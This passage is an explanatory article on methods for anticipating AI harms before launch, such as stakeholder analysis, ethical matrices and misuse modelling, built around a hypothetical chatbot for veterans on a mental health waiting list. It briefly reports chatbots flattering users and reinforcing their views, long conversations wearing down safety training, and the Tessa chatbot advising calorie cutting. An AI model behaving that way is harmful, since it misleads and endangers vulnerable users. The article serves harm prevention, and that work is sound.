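# Anticipating the harms of AI systems before launch: structured methods and the evidence for them

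## What it means to anticipate harm before launch

Anticipating harm means identifying the harms an AI system could cause, and preparing to prevent or respond to them, before the system goes into use. Teams that build or deploy AI systems do this with structured methods, many of which come from older fields such as safety engineering and computer security. Some teams do this voluntarily, but Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, point out that laws, company policies and academic conference rules now require technologists to consider in advance how their AI tools will affect society. They add that computer scientists lack the training and methods to do so.

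### An example: a chatbot for veterans on a waiting list

Katzman and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs health care for former members of the armed forces, proposes a pilot programme. Veterans who have asked for mental health support receive a mobile app with a chatbot to use while they wait to see a counsellor. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that generates replies using patterns of human language learned from massive amounts of text. It is meant to support veterans during the wait, not to replace the counsellor. Some may be in acute distress, and they use the app on their own phones, often with no clinician present.

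ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, analysed figures that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) published for early February 2026. More than half of the VA's hospitals and clinics reported that new patients waited longer than the department's 20-day goal for a one-on-one mental health appointment. At the clinic in Ventura, California, the average wait was two and a half months. But the VA's secretary, Doug Collins, told a Senate committee in January that the average wait for new patients was under 20 days, and a spokesperson accused ProPublica of picking out problems at a handful of sites. Both figures could be correct if the busiest sites have the shortest waits, because the average across all patients could then be under 20 days even though most sites exceed it.

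The Food and Drug Administration has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* on chatbots and mental health from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Some developers design chatbots for this purpose, including for support between visits to a counsellor. People also use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, although these tend to flatter users and reinforce their views. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Veterans on the waiting list may be doing the same, so the VA's team should compare its app with what they would otherwise use, as well as with no support.

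### Harm, hazard, risk and stakeholders

A harm is a setback to a person, group or society that a system causes or contributes to, whether or not the system works as designed. A chatbot for veterans could cause harm by malfunctioning, for example by overlooking a user's mention of suicide. It could also contribute to harm while working well, if the Department of Veterans Affairs cited its popularity as a reason to cut in-person counselling and some veterans were worse off as a result.

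A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, it is a hazard if a veteran tells a chatbot that he plans to hurt himself, and the chatbot carries on an ordinary conversation and alerts nobody. Whether harm follows depends on the veteran's condition at the time and on who else is around. Some sources use the word more loosely. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) applies "AI incident" to actual harm and "AI hazard" to potential danger, and an essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University uses "hazard" for the possibility of future harm. The narrower sense is more useful in practice, because a team can search for a particular state of the system and remove it.

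The same essay recommends beginning with the harm and tracing back everything that contributes to it, including organisations and their staff. Much AI safety practice instead begins with a hazard, such as a model's ability to produce some dangerous output, and works out how it could lead to harm. The essay compares this approach to the response to Hurricane Katrina. The authorities treated the broken levee as the hazard and built flood defences for $14.5 billion, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

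NIST, the US standards institute, defines risk in its AI Risk Management Framework as a combination of how likely an event is and how severe its consequences would be. Teams often multiply the two. With many users, even a small likelihood matters: if 20,000 veterans each hold ten conversations with the chatbot, and it mishandles a disclosure of suicidal intent in one conversation out of 100,000, the team should expect two failures. Before launch, nobody has observed that rate, so any figure is a judgement. Katzman and colleagues warn that technical experts tend to overlook how much such ratings depend on normative and often political choices.

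Stakeholders are the people whom a system can affect. Direct stakeholders use the system or are the subject of its outputs. For the chatbot, these are the veterans and any counsellor who reads a summary of their chats. Indirect stakeholders, such as a veteran's family or the staff of a crisis line that receives more calls after the launch, are affected without any contact with the system. Developers are often remote from both groups. Griffin (2024) observes in *Addressing Harms*, an article for a task force of US computing researchers, that affected communities easily see many harms that a technology's creators miss.

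### Why anticipation differs from prediction

Whether a predicted harm occurs does not show how well a team anticipated it. Suppose the VA's team foresees that veterans will come to depend on the chatbot and drop out of human counselling. The team limits the length of sessions and has a counsellor telephone each veteran every week, and the dependence never develops. The exercise succeeded even though the forecast was wrong. Katzman and colleagues make this point in general terms and treat foresight as only one of four stages, alongside planning, action and governance, and evaluation.

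The difference between forecasting and foresight affects which outcomes a team looks for. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) describes foresight as exploring the full range of possible futures, including unlikely and unexpected ones. A forecaster can reasonably ignore an outcome with a one per cent chance, but the VA's team cannot if the outcome is a death that a telephone call might prevent.

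Success in anticipating harm is hard to measure, because when a foreseen harm fails to appear, the precaution may have stopped it or it may never have been on its way. Counting correct forecasts would penalise teams that prevented the harms they foresaw. Katzman and colleagues therefore propose judging teams by how they conducted their exercises, what they documented, whether they acted on what they learned, and what they prepared for harms that occur anyway. They would also apply this test in law. Several policies refer to "reasonably foreseeable" harms without saying which harms those are. Under the proposal, a developer who skipped a stage, or did it badly, would be liable when harm followed. The weakness is that a company can complete every stage on paper and change very little. Katzman and colleagues accept that some companies will treat the exercise superficially, but argue that the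 documents would at least give auditors something to examine afterwards.

### Five types of harm

A team also needs some idea of what kinds of harm exist. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorts the harms they describe into five types. The table gives an example of each type from that literature and a possible counterpart for the veterans' chatbot.

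| Type | What happens | Example | Possible counterpart in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources from groups that society already disadvantages | Advertisers target housing adverts by race, and minority buyers and renters see fewer homes | Veterans without a smartphone wait longer, because the VA gives app users priority |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups than for others | Speech recognition systems had a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers | Transgender veterans receive poorer answers on sensitive topics |
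| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's agency, privacy or well-being | A woman left a controlling partner, and later discovered a second person connected to her car through its app | A veteran comes to depend on the chatbot and withdraws from other people |
| Representational | A system reinforces beliefs that place some social groups below others | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned Black women disproportionately | The chatbot addresses every veteran as a man |
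| Social system | A system worsens inequality or destabilises institutions, culture or the environment | Automated accounts create a false impression of mass agreement and sway votes | The VA cites heavy use of the chatbot to justify cutting in-person services |

These types overlap, and Shelby and colleagues found more than one in about 80 per cent of the articles. A speech system that handles someone's dialect poorly gives that person worse service, and if an employer uses it to process video applications, the person may also miss out on a job. A team should therefore use the types as prompts and not worry much about which type a harm belongs to.

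The list has gaps. The literature behind it was mainly academic, in English and Western in outlook, and Shelby and colleagues finished collecting material from it in July 2022, before general-purpose chatbots came into wide use. They also point out that any such taxonomy makes a team less reliant on what its members happen to think of, but can discourage them from thinking of harms it leaves out.

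### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Effects appear only as people adopt a technology and organise their work around it, and by then many of them have an interest in keeping it. The VA's team can rewrite the chatbot's instructions in an afternoon before launch, but two years later clinics may have planned their staffing around the chatbot.

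Putting a system into use does not always reveal the harms that were unknown before launch. The VA's inspector general examined two general-purpose chat tools that the department gives its own staff, and which clinical staff were using to draft notes and summarise patients' care. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (VA OIG, 2026) found that the VA had not classed these tools as high-impact, which would have required testing before deployment, although it had classed a dedicated note-writing tool with similar functions that way. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. Nothing marks a note as AI-written, so the VA cannot readily find patterns of error or investigate them. It would have been simpler to decide how to mark these notes before staff began writing them. The department has since agreed to the recommendations, one of them only in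 principle, and has begun to add AI-related events to its safety reporting system.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, concludes that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. New technologies often carry familiar risks. For example, a new kind of engine may emit a pollutant whose behaviour chemists already understand. Control has proved harder where the risk depends on how people and institutions respond to a technology, or where its capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. The veterans' chatbot carries both kinds of risk. Like any service that stores health records, it could leak them, and the VA knows a good deal about preventing that. Months of conversation with an agreeable program may also affect a person's willingness to see a counsellor, and nobody knows nearly as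 much about that risk.

Collingridge also proposed remedies, but Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected these and focused on the dilemma. He advised decision-makers to keep several options open, to prefer decisions they can correct, and to choose technologies whose performance suffers least from error. For the VA, this would favour a pilot at a few clinics that keep their counsellors over a national launch that relies on savings from no longer employing counsellors. Writers on anticipatory governance reason similarly. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes anticipatory governance as the capacity to manage emerging technologies while effective intervention is still possible.

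Harms can also go unforeseen because people have little incentive to look for them. Griffin describes many harms as "willfully unforeseen" because companies reward employees for writing code and universities reward publications and grants. No method of foresight corrects this on its own, because someone has to want to know what could go wrong.

### Three places to start, and five kinds of evidence

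A team can start its search for harms in three ways. It can list everyone the chatbot affects and work out what each of them could lose. It can consider deliberate misuse, such as who might want a distressed veteran's chat history and how they would get it. Or it can examine how the chatbot, the app or the staff around them could fail, including when people use the chatbot in ways its designers never intended but could have expected. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of very long conversations, which wear down a chatbot's safety training, and compares them with the "ordinary abuse" that car makers must allow for.

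Whether the methods work is an empirical matter, and the evidence comes in five kinds.

- Experiments can show whether people who use a method list more harms, or different ones, than people who do not. They usually involve short exercises, and a longer list does not mean that anyone prevented anything.
- Side-by-side comparisons, in which analysts apply two methods to the same system, can show what one method finds and the other misses. The result depends partly on the analysts' skill.
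- Studies of teams at work, through interviews and documents, can show whether practitioners use a method and what gets in their way. They cannot isolate its effect on the product.
- Published review processes show what an organisation has committed itself to do, but not how well its staff do it.
- Incident records show harms that happened, and sometimes whether a team could have foreseen them. They miss harms that nobody reported, and they cannot count the harms that a team prevented.

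## Starting from the people affected: stakeholder analysis and ethical matrices

A team that starts its search for harms by listing the people affected by the veterans' chatbot will easily think of the veterans, their counsellors and the VA. It is more likely to forget people who will never open the app, and several published methods are designed largely to make teams look for them.

### Listing direct and indirect stakeholders

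Much of this work draws on value sensitive design, an approach that the computing researcher Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s. Designers who follow it identify the direct and indirect stakeholders and the values at stake for them, study how those people experience the technology, and examine how particular features support or undermine those values. Each of these tasks can change the others. An interview with a veteran's wife, for example, might lead the team to add a group of stakeholders or drop a feature.

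Microsoft's method, harms modelling, opens with questions that its *Foundations of assessing harm* credits to value sensitive design. The team asks what its customers value, how they should benefit and how the technology could harm them, then asks the same about people who are not customers. Microsoft also lists groups to check, including the project's sponsors and builders, bystanders, other institutions, minorities and future generations. For the VA app, "customer" could mean the department, which would pay for it, or veterans, who would use it.

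*Ethical Toolkit* (Vallor, 2018), a set of exercises from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, starts with why technology teams leave people out. Members of a close-knit group can come to think alike. They may also have had similar schooling, incomes and habits from the beginning, which Vallor calls a "bubble" mentality. Some believe that a company owes the public nothing beyond obeying the law, which Vallor calls the "Friedman fallacy" after the economist Milton Friedman. The VA has no shareholders, but its managers could reason in much the same way under pressure to shorten waiting lists.

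Vallor's exercise for countering these habits, "expanding the ethical circle", gives a team six sets of questions to discuss in a dedicated session. In shortened form, with possible answers for the chatbot, they are:

- Whose interests have we assumed instead of asking about? The team may assume that veterans want someone to talk to, when some only want a date for their appointment.
- Whom will the product affect directly? Veterans and their counsellors.
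- Whom will it affect indirectly, in significant ways? Partners, children and the staff of crisis lines.
- Who might use it unexpectedly, or for purposes we did not intend? A veteran's teenage son might pick up the phone.
- Who is at substantial risk of harm, and have they given meaningful consent? A veteran in acute distress may tap "I agree" without reading anything.
- Who is unlikely to use it but may have strong opinions about it? Veterans' organisations and the counsellors' union.

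Vallor follows the questions about both direct and indirect stakeholders with "have we asked?" A team can write a long list of stakeholders without having asked them.

### Deciding where to stop

The list of people affected could go on almost indefinitely. A chatbot that the public pays for affects taxpayers, and a veteran's recovery affects his employer. The ethical matrix, devised by the bioethicist Ben Mepham, is a table with a row for each stakeholder group, and its users have had to decide how many groups to include. *Ethical Matrix Manual* (Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues, 2006) gives two tests for including a group. The group must have "ethical standing", meaning that it matters in its own right and not only as a means to someone else's ends. The technology must also affect it in a systematically different way from the other groups. Food producers are also consumers, for example, but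 a new farming technique usually affects them differently in each role. Most users have used four groups, although a matrix for the Norwegian fishing industry had seven, including future generations.

People disagree about whether some things have ethical standing, and the Food Ethics Council's *Ethical Matrix* (2019) gives plants as an example. With a chatbot, nearly every group on the list consists of people, so the second test decides most cases. The employer gains or loses depending on whether the veteran recovers, so a row for employers would mostly repeat the veterans' row. Veterans who have previously attempted suicide may need their own row, because a poor answer that would only annoy another user could endanger them.

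A team can reasonably stop adding groups when a new one would only repeat harms already recorded for others. It should be more reluctant to leave out a small group that could suffer severely, and it should note which groups it left out, because these judgements can be wrong. Mepham (2000) admits in *The role of food ethics in food policy* that the choice of groups is partly subjective. Mepham's analysis of a hormone for dairy cows had no row for society as a whole. It used the consumers' row to cover the wider economic effects, since almost everyone in Western countries consumes milk.

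### From a list of people to a list of harms

Once a Microsoft team has defined the system's purpose, uses and stakeholders, it writes down possible harms using four sentence templates, each covering a different situation.

| Situation | A harm sentence for the veterans' chatbot |
|---|---|
| Intended use | If veterans use the chatbot for company at night, a veteran could sleep less and withdraw from his family |
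| Unintended use | If a veteran tried to use the chatbot to decide whether to stop taking a medicine, he could become seriously ill |
| System error | If the chatbot failed to recognise a disclosure of suicidal intent, a veteran in danger could get no help |
| Misuse | An abusive partner could use the saved conversations to control a veteran |

The templates are simple, but every sentence has to name a person or group who could be harmed, so a team cannot just write "privacy" or "bias".

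To help teams think of more harms, Microsoft's *Types of harm* lists many categories, each with questions and an example. One category, overreliance on automation, is very close to the VA's case. Its example is a chatbot that people rely on for mental health counselling instead of a trained professional, and one of its questions is how depending only on an artificial agent could affect a person.

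The team then rates each type of harm on four factors: how severe it would be, how many people it would reach, how likely it is and how often it would happen. Microsoft has published a completed example that covers ten types. It rates three as high (emotional distress, loss of privacy and manipulation), two as moderate and five as low. The ratings are qualitative, and Microsoft gives no formula for combining the four factors. Finally, the team goes back to the stakeholders it thinks the system could harm, asks them for more information, tests its ideas for dealing with the worst harms and uses the results in the design.

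The weak point is the rating. In Microsoft's example, each row is a type of harm, so the team decides what matters most without distinguishing between stakeholders. A single rating for loss of privacy has to cover both mild embarrassment for thousands of veterans and grave danger to one woman whose former husband's friend has typed her new address into a chat.

Consequence scanning is a lighter method. Doteveryone, a British think tank, designed it for teams that build software in short, repeated cycles. According to Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning*, a team needs few materials and little expertise. It meets to answer three questions about a product or feature:

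1. What are the intended and unintended consequences?
2. Which positive consequences does the team want to focus on?
3. Which consequences does it want to mitigate?

Someone logs the answers and assigns responsibility for acting on each, and the team adds that work to its ordinary task list. Doteveryone recommends holding a session when the team first conceives the product, again when it plans development, and again whenever it creates a feature. The software company Salesforce uses the process, and its *Plan a Consequence Scanning Workshop* divides the session into a phase for ideas and a phase for action. mySociety, a British charity that builds civic websites, had long experience of services in which people report things by placing a pin on a map. According to its *What is consequence scanning?*, it used the process when it considered the same design for reports about people.

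A short session has the advantage that a team can repeat it. Suppose the VA's team decides, six months after launch, to let family members log in. Family members would then change from indirect to direct stakeholders, which a single exercise at the start of the project would not have covered. But the three questions don't require the team to list the people affected. Doteveryone supplies separate prompts about consequences beyond the user, and a team in a hurry could easily skip them.

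### The ethical matrix in food biotechnology

Mepham introduced the ethical matrix in 1994 to help people with little training in ethics judge new food and farming technologies. Its columns come from medical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed four principles for doctors: do no harm, do good, respect the patient's autonomy and treat patients justly. Mepham merged the first two into "wellbeing", which left three columns.

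Each column also stands for a tradition in moral philosophy. Wellbeing represents utilitarianism, which judges actions by their outcomes. Autonomy represents Kant's view that people are ends in themselves, and justice represents John Rawls's theory of fairness. Schroeder and Palmer, who examined the matrix's philosophical roots, observe that combining theories does not create a new one, and that Mepham never intended it to.

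The original rows were consumers, producers, the treated animals or other organisms, and wild plants and animals. Each of the twelve cells describes what respecting one principle means for one group. For consumers, autonomy means being able to choose, for example through labelling. For a dairy cow, it means being free to behave naturally. Mepham applied the matrix to bovine somatotrophin, a genetically engineered hormone that farmers inject every two weeks. Supporters claim it raises milk yields by 10 to 15 per cent. For each cell, the user asks whether the hormone would make things better or worse than they are now.

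Many users score the cells from −2 to +2, but Mepham and colleagues call adding the scores up "a serious misuse" of the matrix. Suppose a team scores the chatbot +2 for veterans, who get some support sooner, +1 for counsellors, who get a summary, and −2 for people in danger whose calls to a crisis line now go unanswered. The total is +1, even though someone could die. The scores are only shorthand for "quite" and "very", the cells do not carry equal weight, and many people think the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good. The manual therefore separates filling in the cells, which it calls analysis, from weighing them, which it calls evaluation and on which people may well disagree.

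A comparison with the present situation can also leave out better alternatives. The chatbot might look better than leaving veterans with nothing for two months and still be worse than a weekly telephone call from a nurse. The call will appear in the matrix only if someone proposes it as an alternative.

### The matrix applied to algorithms

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who audits algorithms, and the philosopher Hanna Gunn adapted the matrix for AI in a 2020 book chapter, *Near-Term Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Matrix*. The rows are still stakeholders, but the columns, as O'Neil explains in *Algorithmic Stakeholders*, are now those stakeholders' concerns about the system. If members of a group have different concerns, the group splits into several rows. For a hiring algorithm, for example, older candidates get their own row because they may worry about age discrimination.

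*Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023), a statement to a US Senate forum, describes three steps for auditing an AI system. First, the auditors define a use case, meaning who uses the system, where, on whom and to decide what. They then ask each stakeholder group how the system could fail or succeed from that group's point of view. Lastly, they check which concerns are real, measure them where they can and decide which need attention first. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides on the California State Assembly's website, adds a step in which the auditors develop statistical tests and remedies for the main risks.

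O'Neil, Appel and Tyner-Monroe (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, illustrate the ethical matrix with a payments company that uses an algorithm to detect fraud. When the algorithm wrongly flags a payment, the company freezes the customer's account, which is a serious problem for the customer and a moderate one for the company. When the algorithm misses a fraud, the company loses money and honest customers hardly care. The company would miss this difference if it looked only at its overall error rate. The auditors colour a cell red if a stakeholder could suffer grave harm or the system would break a firm rule such as a law, yellow if there is some ethical worry, and green if there is none.

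Mepham's columns are fixed principles, so the team has to consider fairness to every group, even when nobody has raised it. O'Neil's columns are more concrete and easier to test, but they depend heavily on whom the auditors have talked to.

O'Neil and colleagues also sketch a matrix for a real chatbot. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, laid off five paid staff and closed a helpline that nearly 70,000 people had used the year before. It planned to replace the helpline with a chatbot called Tessa, but withdrew Tessa that same month after users posted screenshots in which it recommended cutting calories. In the matrix, visitors with eating disorders have a separate row from other visitors, because bad advice could trigger a relapse. The other rows are for the charity, the company that built Tessa, and psychologists and other practitioners.

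O'Neil and colleagues argue that an audit of this kind could have prevented the failure. This is plausible, since diet advice is an obvious concern once people with eating disorders have their own row in the matrix. But the team drew up the matrix after the failure, already knowing what had gone wrong. They also gave no separate row to the helpline workers who lost their jobs, although their article describes the layoffs.

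### A matrix for the veterans' chatbot

The VA's team could draw up a similar table before launch, with four stakeholder groups as rows and three of the chatbot's behaviours as columns. Veterans and counsellors are direct stakeholders, and the other two groups are indirect. The colours follow O'Neil's scheme.

| | Replies at any hour, for as long as the veteran writes | Urges the veteran to ring a crisis line if a message suggests suicidal intent | Sends the counsellor a summary before the first appointment |
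|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans on the waiting list | Yellow: a veteran relies on the chatbot and gives up the appointment | Red: the chatbot misses an indirect disclosure, and a veteran in danger gets no help | Yellow: a veteran worries about the record and hides how bad things are |
| Counsellors | Yellow: a veteran arrives with a mistaken self-diagnosis that the chatbot encouraged | Yellow: a counsellor learns of a crisis weeks after it happened | Red: the summary omits a warning sign, and the counsellor plans treatment without it |
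| Partners | Yellow: a veteran confides in the chatbot and stops talking at home | Yellow: a partner who could have helped hears nothing | Yellow: details of a partner's drinking or illness enter a health record without consent |
| Other callers to the crisis line | Green: no harm found | Red: unnecessary calls lengthen the queue, and a caller in danger hangs up | Green: no harm found |

The middle column shows why indirect stakeholders need rows. If the team considers only the veterans, the obvious remedy for a missed disclosure seems to be making the chatbot refer people on weaker signs. A veteran who did not need the referral would lose only a few minutes, so the team would have every reason to keep lowering the threshold.

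The last row shows the harm this could do. Suppose 20,000 veterans each hold ten conversations over three months, and the chatbot recommends the crisis line in one conversation out of 50. That makes 4,000 referrals. If half of these lead to a call, the line receives about 22 extra calls a day, most of them from people who are not in immediate danger. Unless the line has spare staff, other callers wait longer, and some of them may be in much greater danger than the veterans referred. These callers have never used the app, so the team would not learn of the harm from user feedback or the app's data.

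The team could then ask the crisis line how many extra calls it can take, and pay for more staff if necessary. Or it could have a nurse at the clinic ring veterans whose messages are ambiguous, and keep the crisis line for clear cases. It should not simply raise the threshold again, because the veterans' row still has a red cell.

### The team's own blind spots

All of these methods require a team to imagine other people's lives, and the team can only imagine what its members' experience allows. A group of software engineers in their thirties may fill in the partners' row quickly and confidently without ever having lived with someone who has post-traumatic stress disorder. The finished table would still look complete, and a green cell would look the same whether the team had investigated thoroughly or knew too little to see the problem.

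The people who developed these methods largely concede this. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, an essay by the head of the company's Ethics & Society group, remarks that however often designers exercise their moral imagination, "it's still our imagination". O'Neil accepts that the discussion of each cell is subjective and would vary with the people involved, and presents the matrix as a way to avoid overlooking obvious problems. Mepham and colleagues warn that what users get out of a matrix depends entirely on what they put in.

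More elaborate exercises do not necessarily help. In Microsoft's card game Judgment Call, team members write reviews of their product from a stakeholder's point of view. This may make them more sympathetic, but they are still inventing the reviews. Ready-made lists of harms bring in ideas from outside the team, but they reflect the choices of whoever compiled them. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that the taxonomies companies publish tend to serve the companies' operational needs, and that their vocabulary favours technical fixes over people's rights. Software such as the research tools AHA! and ECHO can automate parts of the matrix and suggest more entries, but people still have to judge which suggestions are realistic.

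### Asking the people affected

The usual approach is to ask the people affected what harms they foresee. In CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, Kristian Hammond, who directs a centre for AI safety at Northwestern University, recommends that developers have potential users write scenarios of good and bad outcomes instead of trying to "hallucinate harms" themselves. He reasons that practitioners know their own field, so a journalist can see how a tool for journalists might go wrong. Researchers have also tried asking laypeople to name harms.

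Vallor gives an invented example of what a team might learn. A company is designing an app to help young people with autism in social settings. None of the designers is autistic, and the company has them do the exercise so that their enthusiasm does not blind them to drawbacks. They talk to young autism activists and care professionals and learn that they have relied on stereotypes, that some planned features would not help many users, and that many autistic people do not regard autism as a problem for technology to solve. The designers go ahead with different goals and stay in contact with the people they consulted. Because the example is invented, it illustrates how consultation is supposed to work but is not evidence of how often it works that way.

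One way for teams to consult people is to hold a workshop that fills in an ethical matrix. In the procedure Mepham and colleagues describe, the organisers send out briefing papers at least two weeks ahead. At the workshop, participants hear and question a balanced set of experts, then work through the cells in a series of discussions. Afterwards they check that the draft report represents what they said. Someone speaks for groups that cannot attend, such as farm animals. In the VA's case, this might be the best way to represent veterans in acute distress, whom it would be wrong to put through a workshop. Former patients who spent months on the waiting list could speak for them with some authority.

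The organisers must also decide how much of the matrix to define in advance. If they choose the rows and columns themselves, the discussion stays focused, but it may look undemocratic and the organisers could steer it, deliberately or not. If the participants choose them, the workshop takes longer, and people who have misunderstood the exercise may use it to push a view they already hold. But participants can also improve a matrix. In the Norwegian fisheries case, discussions with fishermen, consumers and others led to a "dignity" column replacing the one for autonomy, and the fishermen's cell came to include respect for their occupation.

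Microsoft adapted the community jury from the citizens' jury, in which members of the public hear evidence on a policy question and deliberate. A community jury is shorter, and its jurors question the product's engineers, designers and project managers directly. The jurors should reflect the diversity of the community that the technology will serve, and a neutral moderator leads the discussion. Microsoft recommends at least one and a half to three hours, so that jurors have time to absorb unfamiliar information and work on solutions with the team.

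A third option is to pay a small group of advisers from the affected communities for the length of the project. The VA might recruit four veterans, two partners and a crisis line supervisor, and meet them every month. They would come to know the system well enough to comment on a new feature before anyone builds it, which a jury that sits for one afternoon cannot do. Payment also lets people take part who could not otherwise afford to miss a day's work. The supervisor could quickly tell the team how many extra calls on a Saturday night would start a queue.

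### Cost, selection and power

Mepham and colleagues describe public workshops as both the main reason for inventing the ethical matrix and its "most formidable practical challenge". Funds, space and time limit how many people can attend, and the organisers may doubt whether participants have had long enough to understand the issues. A team that releases a new feature every two weeks cannot hold a workshop for each one. It could use consequence scanning for routine changes and consult outsiders again when a change affects a new group or could cause serious harm.

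Choosing participants is difficult. Mepham and colleagues point out that a search for ordinary opinion will produce a very different list from a search for well-known supporters and critics, who may feel less free to change their minds. O'Neil and colleagues acknowledge that no audit can find a representative for every perspective. For the VA, the easiest veterans to reach are probably those who belong to veterans' organisations and answer emails, but those most at risk may do neither. Long-serving advisers may also have started to think like the team after a year of monthly meetings and fees.

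Even a well-chosen group may have no influence over the decision, and the history of Microsoft's toolkit is discouraging. The company's ethics and society team, which created the toolkit, had about 30 members in 2020. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the company cut the team to roughly seven in October 2022 and told the remaining members in March 2023 that it was eliminating the team. An executive had attributed the 2022 cut to "very very high" pressure to get new AI models to customers quickly.

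In 2022 the team examined Bing Image Creator, a tool that generates pictures from written descriptions. It found that a user who typed an artist's name and a medium could get images almost indistinguishable from that artist's work. The team warned in a memo that this could damage artists, who are indirect stakeholders in such a tool. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would sell an artist's work to people who searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither proposal before it launched the tool in a few countries. Microsoft says it did modify the tool to address concerns in the memo. On either account, the team anticipated the harm correctly, but other people decided what to do about it. A jury of outsiders that meets once would probably have even less power than the company's own specialists had.

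Microsoft's documentation now gives participation less prominence, although the company has not abandoned the approach altogether and says it increased its overall investment in responsible AI despite the layoffs. Its older *Responsible innovation* toolkit page listed Judgment Call, harms modelling and Community Jury. Of these, a newer version lists only harms modelling, described as an "informal framework".

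Consultation without power can itself do harm. An organisation can cite the workshop as evidence that the community supports a product, when the community only answered questions about it. People who gave up their time and saw nothing change may refuse to take part again. DataIQ's *Assess biased algorithms with an ethical matrix* quotes O'Neil as saying that the matrix "shows you who is in power", and the chatbot's matrix supports this. It has a red cell for the callers who might wait longer for the crisis line, but they have no say in whether the chatbot launches. The VA's leaders will make that decision, and they do not appear in any row.

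The VA could reduce this problem by settling in advance which decisions are open and what the advisers can do about them. For example, it might promise to answer every concern in writing and not to start the pilot while the advisers consider any red cell unresolved. Managers may well resist the second promise because it could delay the launch. In that case, they should at least tell the advisers before the first meeting that they can only comment.

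## Starting from deliberate misuse: bad-actor modelling and threat modelling

In bad-actor modelling, the team describes who might deliberately misuse the chatbot, what they want and what the chatbot would give them. A team can overlook these people if it only lists those the chatbot might hurt. Security engineers go further and build a threat model, which also sets out how bad actors could misuse the chatbot and what obstacles they would face.

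### Thinking about "the terrible people"

One exercise in Vallor's toolkit has the title "Think About the Terrible People". It opens with a remark that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made in 2017 about why engineers kept having to repair the internet: "it didn't occur to us that there were criminals". The team discusses four questions at key stages of the design. In shortened form, with possible answers for the veterans' chatbot, they are:

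- Who will want to abuse, steal or weaponise it? A controlling partner, or a company that trades in health data.
- Who will use it with "alarming stupidity/irrationality"? A clinic manager might treat frequent chats as proof that a veteran can wait longer.
- What rewards or openings has the design created for these people? It stores months of private conversation in one place.
- How can we remove them? The app could delete conversations after a week.

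The last two questions are the most useful because the VA can change what a controlling partner finds on the phone, but not his behaviour.

In an invented example from Vallor, a company that makes baby monitors plans a small tracking tag for children's collars, so that a parent can watch television downstairs while the children play upstairs. The designers do the exercise and realise that neglectful carers might use the tag as an excuse to leave young children home alone, predators could use the signals to find unattended children, and anyone could hide a tag in a partner's clothes. The company shelves the design until it can restrict the tag to appropriate uses.

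### Misuse cases and hostile personas

Software designers often write use cases, which describe step by step how someone uses a system to get something done. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl observed that use cases support ordinary functions well but security less well, and proposed adding misuse cases, which describe how someone could use the system to cause harm. Designers draw both in the same diagram, with the misuse cases in inverted colours, and mark which uses each misuse threatens and what would mitigate that misuse.

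For example, a veteran rereading last week's conversation is a use case. His partner reading it on the same phone is a misuse case that threatens that use case. An access code for the history would mitigate the misuse, but the partner may insist on knowing the code, so the team has to write another misuse case and find a mitigation for it.

Writing these cases takes little training, yet van Deursen and Cannegieter report that the cases are still not in common use. They think that what a system must not allow seems so obvious to people that nobody writes it down, which leaves the developer to decide.

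Teams may also disagree about which misuse to take seriously. For *Business (mis)Use Cases of Generative AI*, Houde, Liao and colleagues (2020) wrote three short stories about misuse and discussed them with six software engineers at IBM. In one story, an insurer refuses to pay for a woman's treatment because of a faked video that shows her smoking. Some engineers thought such futures were inevitable because fakes were becoming cheap to make. Others trusted the law, the market and better detection to prevent them. When engineers found a story implausible, they also tended to say it was not serious, which confuses likelihood with severity. A team could avoid this by agreeing how bad a misuse would be before debating whether anyone would try it.

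A hostile persona describes one imaginary misuser in detail. Mead (2018) builds one in four steps: the person's motivation, their goals, their skills and other assets, and the misuse cases that follow. The steps appear in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Mead's example is Mike, a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a town and later failed to get a job there. He wants raw sewage to leak into parks and rivers and the leak to look like a malfunction. He knows the equipment and can get the radios that control it. Mead took the story from a real case in Queensland, Australia, where a court convicted Vitek Boden of causing sewage spills in 2000.

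The VA's team might describe Carl, who lives with a veteran and suspects that she plans to leave him. He wants to know what she has told the clinic and whom she trusts. He has no technical skill, but he knows her passcode, pays the phone bill and is at home every evening. Unlike a risk-register entry for "unauthorised access", this persona shows that Carl does not have to break into anything and that the veteran may not be able to refuse safely if he asks to see the phone.

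### Abusability testing

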